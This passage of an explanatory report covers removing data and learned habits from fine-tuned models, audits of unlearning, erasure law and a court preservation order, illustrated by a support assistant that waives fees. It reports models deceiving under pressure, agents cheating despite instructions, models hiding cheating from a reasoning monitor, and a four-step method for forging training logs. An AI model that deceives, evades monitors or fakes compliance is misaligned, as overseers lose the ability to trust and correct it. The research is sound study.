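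A method called PACT adds a short passage to the model's reasoning that describes the pressure and ends with a decision to answer truthfully anyway. It also trains the model on harmless instructions that it should continue to follow. Deception fell to 2.5% in one model and 1.0% in the other, and they kept 25 and 28 of the secrets, respectively. However, ten further training steps on deceptive examples brought most of the deception back.

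### Prevention before training

Since removal is often partial, it may be better to stop a model from learning something in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, much more than models that had received safeguards after training. The filtered models could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt.

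This is prevention, because the filtered models never acquired the knowledge. It doesn't help someone who already has a trained model, unless they can afford to retrain it from scratch. Filtering also works better for knowledge than for conduct. A filter can recognise text about viruses, but a filter for bad conduct would have passed the number lists in the chess experiment, and it would also pass a polite ticket in which an employee waives a fee. The company, however, can cheaply retrain its fine-tune. It could use the approach of Reddy and colleagues to score the old tickets against a few unwanted waivers and find many of the 150 that its search for "waived" missed.

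### Conclusions that outlive their sources

Privacy law has dealt with a similar problem with inferred data, such as the company's prediction of how likely the former customer was to leave. Deleting the tickets doesn't change that prediction, just as deleting a few tickets doesn't change the fee habit.

The GDPR applies to the conclusion itself, however the company arrived at it. California's right to delete is narrower, and a business could argue that it produced the conclusion itself rather than collecting it from the consumer.

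The European approach is useful for conduct too. The company can observe the assistant's habit of waiving fees and judge the habit itself. It doesn't have to prove which tickets taught the habit before deciding that it must be removed.

But the prediction is stored in a database field, so deleting the field removes it. The fee habit is more like a general rule drawn from many customers' records, such as "people who mention a separation tend to pay late". The company can generally keep such a rule, as it can keep a count of complaints. When erasure law covers a conclusion that remains after its sources are deleted, it does so because the conclusion is about a particular person, which the fee habit is not.

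### "Do not waive fees" and never having learned to

Adding "do not waive fees" to the assistant's instructions would be the quickest remedy, but the assistant would still have the habit it learned, and the instruction would have to overcome it every time. In Vaid's experiments, every agent's instructions forbade cheating, but most agents cheated anyway once they had seen a cheat succeed.

An instruction can trigger the behavior it forbids. In one test, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The instruction was meant to explain the odd answers, so that the models wouldn't adopt the character elsewhere. When tested without any instruction, most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. But when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters, some of them claimed to be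 Hitler at substantial rates. The instruction's resemblance to the training data affected them more than its meaning did.

Training the assistant with penalties for waiving fees carries a different risk. Vaid cites research in which Baker and colleagues penalised models when a monitor found plans to cheat in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models continued to cheat but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning.

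An assistant that had never learned from any of the 600 tickets wouldn't quite meet the company's needs either. It would have seen no examples of how staff handle these requests, and if the base model is inclined to please people, it might waive fees anyway. Xu and colleagues distinguish between removing something from a model and replacing one association with another, and the fee habit mostly calls for replacement. The assistant should learn that staff sometimes waive fees, and that a supervisor has to agree first.

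The company can teach the model this by correcting the tickets. Where its records confirm that a supervisor agreed by phone, the company adds a line saying so, and it leaves out the waivers it can't confirm. It then fine-tunes the base model again on the corrected tickets. The experiments with flawed code suggest that this could work, because adding a legitimate reason to the same code largely prevented the broad misbehaviour.

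Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, trained on the flawed code along with a legitimate reason for it, still gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a prompt resembled that reason. The new assistant might fail in the same way, waiving a fee whenever a customer writes "your supervisor already agreed to this". The company should include training examples in which a customer makes that claim and the assistant checks it, as Tang and Khanna trained their models on both the pressure and the right response to it.

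The company can also change the billing system to reject any waiver without a supervisor's code, though the model would still have the habit of waiving fees. A similar block on the former customer's data would count only as suppression rather than erasure. But the block may be enough for the fees, because the company has no duty to remove that behavior from the model.

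## How can anyone show that a removal worked?

The former customer may ask the broadband company how it knows the tickets are gone, and the company's managers will want to know whether the corrected assistant has stopped waiving fees. For the tickets, the GDPR puts the burden of proof on the company, so it isn't enough for the staff to believe they deleted everything.

The good practices the EDPB lists from its survey include using software that automatically records proof of each deletion. Some controllers also send their own staff fake erasure requests to check that they follow the procedure. The broadband company could extend this test by inventing a customer, adding the customer's tickets to the training data and later requesting erasure. If the invented customer still appears in a backup, a summary or the assistant's answers, the procedure has a gap. Finding no trace is weaker evidence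 that the procedure works, because the company knew from the start where it had put this customer's data.

### Certificates, logs, searches and inspections

The company could offer the former customer several kinds of proof, and most of them are weaker for a model than for a database.

| Proof | Tickets in a database | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Signed certificate | Makes someone answerable if the tickets turn up | The same, but the person signing may not know what the weights contain |
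| Process log | Lists the delete commands and when they ran | Lists the tickets that the company says it used for retraining |
| Search that finds nothing | Strong evidence for every place searched | Covers only the prompts and attacks that someone tried |
| Outside inspection | Can find copies that the company overlooked | Can confirm the retraining if the inspector observes or repeats it |

A certificate mainly gives its signer a reason to be careful. Clarifai's, for example, gave outsiders no way to check the company's servers. For a database, a log and a search work well together, because the log records what the company did and the search shows whether the deletion worked.

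None of these rules out a secret copy. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) note in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* that this possibility generally prevents a company from proving deletion to a user, except under special conditions such as a known limit on the company's storage. They therefore ask how an honest company can tell whether it has complied.

Their answer compares two worlds. In the real world, a customer $Y$ sends data to the company $X$ and later has them deleted. In the ideal world, $Y$ never contacts the company. Everyone else, $Z$, is present in both. The company is *deletion-compliant* if

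$$(\text{state}_X, \text{view}_Z)_{\text{real}} \approx (\text{state}_X, \text{view}_Z)_{\text{ideal}}$$

where $\text{state}_X$ is what the company's memory contains after the deletion, $\text{view}_Z$ is what everyone else has seen, and $\approx$ means that the two sides have the same or nearly the same probability distribution. This extends the idea behind exact unlearning from one model to the whole company.

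The definition is stricter than the law. The company would have to correct its count of 2,310 complaints, and even an entry in its deletion log is a trace that wouldn't exist in the ideal world. The basic version also prohibits sharing the customer's data with anyone, although Garg and colleagues describe a variant for companies that pass on deletion requests. In *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, Godin and Lamontagne (2022) object that the definition combines deletion with privacy and so excludes many ordinary systems in which users see each other's information. They propose a definition that covers only deletion.

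### Why the final weights prove nothing

Suppose the company says it has retrained the fine-tune without the former customer's tickets, and gives an inspector the new weights and a training log. The weights alone don't prove this because, as Bourtoule and colleagues noted, training on different data can produce the same weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that adding the log doesn't solve the problem.

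Training changes the weights in small steps, each based on a batch of examples:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla L(w_t, x_i)$$

Here $w_t$ is the weights at step $t$, $\eta$ is the step size, $b$ is the number of examples in the batch, and $\nabla L(w_t, x_i)$ is the gradient for example $x_i$. Only the average gradient affects the weights, so two different batches with nearly the same average produce nearly the same step. A dishonest company could use this to fake a retraining:

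1. It takes the log of the original training, with the batch and the saved weights for each step.
2. It finds every step that used one of the former customer's tickets.
3. For each of these steps, it draws many random batches from the other tickets and picks the one that best reproduces the recorded change.
4. It writes that batch into the log and leaves the weights as they were.

An inspector who repeats a step from this log will get almost exactly the recorded weights. The inspector can't require an exact match, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. Thudi and colleagues call the technique *forging* and tested it on LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about 0.000001. When they drew the replacements from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error was still below 0.0001.

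"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that the only auditable claim a company can make about a removal is that it followed a particular procedure, which someone outside the company must be able to check.

The experiment used one small network, and the researchers accept that a stricter check might detect their forgeries. A bad result can still count against the company, too. If the new model completes "the customer at 12 Mill Lane is" with "going through a divorce", a log won't persuade anyone that the removal worked.

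An inspector could make forging much harder by choosing the random order of the tickets before the retraining starts, so that the company couldn't select batches that lead back to the old weights. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, which proves which data went into a calculation, but they note that a company could still run a forged selection through it, so an auditor would also need to control where the data came from. Such checks would cost too much for most individuals, but a regulator could carry them out on their behalf. For an adapter trained on 400,000 tickets, an inspector could probably just watch the whole run.

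### Testing the model itself

A company that used an approximate method has no retraining to inspect, so it has to test the model. Many researchers use membership inference, the kind of attack that CNIL's PANAME project is packaging for wider use. They usually report an AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random deleted record above a random record the model never saw. Many papers treat an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, as a sign of forgetting, but a stronger attack might still tell the deleted records from the unseen ones.

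A comparison with a retrained model is more informative, but it requires the retraining the company wanted to avoid. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) therefore calls definitions of unlearning based on this comparison generally not auditable, and proposes a test of statistical independence instead.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, developed an audit that can disprove a claim of unlearning. They divided the removable data into batches and trained a model on a random half of them plus the data to keep. They then unlearned that half and had an auditor guess from the resulting model which batches had been used in training. If unlearning succeeded, the auditor should do no better than chance. If the auditor does better, the result gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, the number that limits how far an unlearned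 model may differ from a retrained one.

An $\varepsilon$ of 10 already allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, with the data to remove chosen at random, the audit gave these lower bounds:

- 79.5 for gradient ascent followed by training on the remaining data;
- 81.5 for training on the remaining data alone;
- 142.5 for a method whose mathematical guarantee holds only for a simpler type of model.

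These values are so high that the methods guarantee almost nothing. But on a model trained on Shakespeare's plays, the bound for gradient ascent was only 0.17, so a result for one dataset may not hold for another.

The audit's bounds were much lower for two methods whose guarantees did apply. For one of them, which adds noise during unlearning, the bound stayed near zero even with the guaranteed $\varepsilon$ set to 100,000. A guarantee that loose provides no meaningful protection, so either the method works far better than guaranteed or the audit is too weak to detect the data's remaining influence. Because the audit may be too weak, a low bound doesn't prove that the data are gone.

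The audit also takes a lot of computation. For each setting of the methods without a valid guarantee, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used 50 runs of training and unlearning to calibrate the auditor and 10 more to test it. A company might manage this for a small adapter, but could hardly do it for a large base model.

### Testing the test

In *Deletion You Can Check* (November 2026), Gulati and Wunder proposed an audit that first checks whether its membership test is valid. They trained adapters for two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 records and then treated 200 of these as deleted. They also trained adapters on only the other 800. On these retrained models, a valid test should do no better than chance, which is an AUC of 0.5, and they accepted values from 0.45 to 0.55.

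With scientific abstracts, both models scored about 0.47. With books, Llama scored 0.12 and Qwen 0.26. Scores this low also show a clear separation, because an auditor can reverse the ranking. The test would therefore have rejected models that were never fine-tuned on the deleted records, probably because the "unseen" books came from a different pool. When the researchers used unseen books from the same pool, Qwen's AUC rose to 0.52, but they added this check after seeing the first result and didn't repeat it for Llama.

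The broadband company could make the same mistake by comparing the former customer's old tickets with tickets from this month. The test might detect a change in products or prices rather than whether the model remembers the customer.

A model also has to pass two further checks. The first compares its change with the change that exact retraining causes:

$$\text{TSF}(P) = \frac{L(\theta_{\text{un}}; P) - L(\theta_{\text{ft}}; P)}{L(\theta_{\text{rt}}; D_f) - L(\theta_{\text{ft}}; D_f)}$$

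$L$ is the average loss, $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ is the original fine-tuned model, $\theta_{\text{un}}$ the unlearned model and $\theta_{\text{rt}}$ the retrained one. $P$ is either the deleted records $D_f$ or the retained ones. The score must be at least 0.5 for the deleted records and within 0.2 of zero for the retained ones. The other check requires that the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rise by no more than 10%. An ordinary update that deleted nothing scored 0.13 on the deleted abstracts, so a small change isn't evidence of deletion.

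Gulati and Wunder applied the full audit to Llama models trained on the abstracts. Gradient ascent, negative preference optimization and SCRUB failed at every setting tested. At four of seven strengths, gradient ascent brought the average AUC into the accepted range but raised perplexity on the retained records at least 12-fold. These badly damaged models would have passed if the audit had used only the membership test. The results cover two small models and a limited set of settings, so other settings might pass.

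The researchers also tested whether an auditor could identify individual deleted records by comparing a model before and after deletion. The two best detectors had AUCs above 0.99. But if there were 100 other records for every deleted one, only 37% to 79% of the records they flagged would actually be deleted ones, according to the researchers' projection. The precision is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1 - \pi) f}$$

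where $\pi$ is the share of deleted records, $t$ is the share of them that the detector finds, and $f$ is the share of other records that it flags by mistake. If $t$ is 99% and $f$ is 1%, each deleted record comes with about one false alarm, so half of the flags are wrong.

### Evidence that requires the old model

Both of those detectors need the model from before the deletion, so a company using them would have to keep the model it is supposed to replace.

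A second proposal from November 2026 depends even more on the old model. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, want providers to be able to show a user that they acted on a deletion request. Their measure is the average drop in the log-probability of an answer:

$$G(x, y) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{t \in A} \left[\log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta_u}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

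where $\theta_0$ is the original model, $\theta_u$ is the unlearned one, $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is a token of the answer, $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that token, and $A$ is the set of token positions. They call a method auditable if $G$ clearly separates the deleted records from the retained ones, with 1.0 as a perfect score.

One study tested eleven unlearning methods on the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks, using Llama models with one to eight billion parameters. On TOFU, no method did well on all four criteria: forgetting, keeping other abilities, hiding the deletion from outsiders, and auditability.

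The remedy has two stages. *GapWiden* trains the unlearned model further until $G$ is large for the deleted records and near zero for the others. *GapVeil* then has the original model draft each answer and rejects the draft if the unlearned model assigns it a much lower probability. When 10% of the TOFU authors were to be removed from the eight-billion-parameter model, average auditability rose from 0.944 to 0.997. On MUSE's news articles it rose from 0.846 to 0.993, but the score for keeping other knowledge fell from 0.569 to 0.380.

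These scores are weak evidence of erasure. GapWiden trains the model on the same quantity that the audit measures, so a high score shows that the provider changed how the model responds to certain records, not that the records were removed. The original model also stays in service and generates the draft of every answer, which makes GapVeil an output filter. The user also has to trust the provider's calculation. Tiwary and colleagues warn that if the weights leaked, someone could use the gap to extract the data that people had asked to have deleted.

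### What a clean test says about conduct

The company can test for the fee habit directly. Suppose the corrected assistant handles 300 complaints about late fees and waives none. If its true rate of waiving fees is $p$, the chance of seeing no waivers in $n$ independent tests is $(1 - p)^n$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$, here 1%. If the company receives 2,000 such complaints a month, the test result is still compatible with up to 20 waivers a month.

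Even this limit holds only if real complaints resemble the test complaints. As with the models trained on flawed code, the unwanted behaviour may appear only with certain prompts, such as when a customer claims that a supervisor has already agreed.

The company should therefore publish what its tests covered along with the result, so that a manager can see which cases remain untested. For example, it could state that it tested first complaints made in English by chat, with the memory switched off, but not long conversations or customers who claim to have approval.

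The old assistant should get the same complaints as the new one, much as BEMULA pairs each conversation with a control. If the old assistant waived 70 of 200 fees and the new one waives none, the test can detect the habit. But in situations where the old assistant never waived a fee, finding that the new one doesn't either is little evidence that the correction worked.

The company also has to repeat the tests after each update, compression or change to the documents, because any of these could bring the habit back. It needs new complaints each time, or the engineers may gradually adapt the assistant to the test. Each version has to pass on its own, because a good average can include versions that fail. In one of Gulati and Wunder's settings, the three models met two of the criteria on average, but only one model met both.

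These tests can't prove where the habit came from. Thudi and colleagues point out that forging also undermines attempts to trace a model's behaviour to particular examples, since different data could have produced the same training steps. The company can find likely sources among its tickets, but it can't prove from the weights and the log which ones taught the habit.

### When a court wants the deleted data

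Deletion can destroy evidence that someone else needs. The New York Times and other news organisations sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and on 13 May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered the company to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

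In January, Wang had refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but had asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without a court order. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the judge wanted to know whether the deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement. If they did, a sample of the remaining chats would have been misleading.

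OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the company normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. The court order to keep them covered the free and most paid versions of ChatGPT, but not the versions for large businesses and universities. OpenAI called the order an overreach, asked the judge to reconsider and appealed. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan report in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that within days the judge refused to reconsider, because it was too early to decide whether the order was proportionate.

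On 9 October 2025 the judge approved the parties' agreement to end the general duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to go on saving the output of certain accounts. OpenAI said only a small, audited legal and security team could access the stored data, and only to meet legal obligations.

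Access restrictions like these would satisfy much of the ICO's "beyond use" test. But the chats remained in storage because someone might use them later, and the original order had no end date.

The exception for legal obligations in Article 17 of the GDPR covers only EU and member state law, so an American order doesn't qualify by itself. The exception for legal claims has no such limit, but it applies only to the extent that keeping the data is necessary. That is hard to argue for the chats of millions of people who had nothing to do with the dispute. The agreement released OpenAI from keeping the European chats but didn't settle whether the GDPR had allowed it to keep them.

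A controller that relies on an exception to erasure still has to protect the data. The EDPB mentions restricting the data's use or moving it to a separate system, and found that some controllers did neither. Others applied the exceptions automatically instead of examining each request. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products without stopping it for everyone.

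### What to keep before wiping an assistant

The broadband company has a smaller version of the same conflict. To stop the fee waivers quickly, an engineer might clear the assistant's memory, delete the old policy and replace the fine-tune in one afternoon. The waivers might stop, but nobody could then establish what had caused them or whether another assistant had the same problem. An investigator would need the following:

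| What to preserve | What it allows the investigator to do |
|---|---|
| The old fine-tune, the base model version and the settings | Replay complaints and compare the old assistant with the new one |
| The full context of each waiver, including instructions and retrieved passages | See what the model was working from when it waived the fee |
| Memory entries, their dates and their lineage | Find the first note that recommended a waiver and everything derived from it |
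| The document store as it was at the time | Test whether the old fee policy caused the waivers |
| Tool logs and billing records | Confirm which waivers took effect and under whose authority |
| The training tickets and the training log | Look for likely sources and train a corrected version |

The saved context is particularly important because a language model can answer the same complaint differently each time. If the company keeps only the model, replaying the complaint may not reproduce the waiver.

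The company should copy all of this before anyone changes the system, and record a hash of each file so an investigator can later confirm the copy is unaltered. It should store the copies securely, name the people who may open them and set a date for deleting them.

But the old fine-tuned model and the tickets contain the former customer's data. An internal audit is not in itself a legal claim, so the company can't simply invoke the exception for legal claims. The customer's dozen tickets are unlikely to matter to an investigation of 400,000 tickets. The company could remove those dozen, repeat the old training with everything else unchanged, and check that the resulting model waives about as many fees as the original. It could then keep the new model as evidence and delete the original.

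The substitute would be good enough to study the habit. It would be less useful in a dispute about a particular waiver, because it isn't the model that made the decision. If the former customer is a party to such a dispute, the company may have grounds to keep the conversation about that fee, but not every other ticket the customer wrote. The company would have to tell the customer what it was keeping and why, and should say when it expects to delete the conversation.
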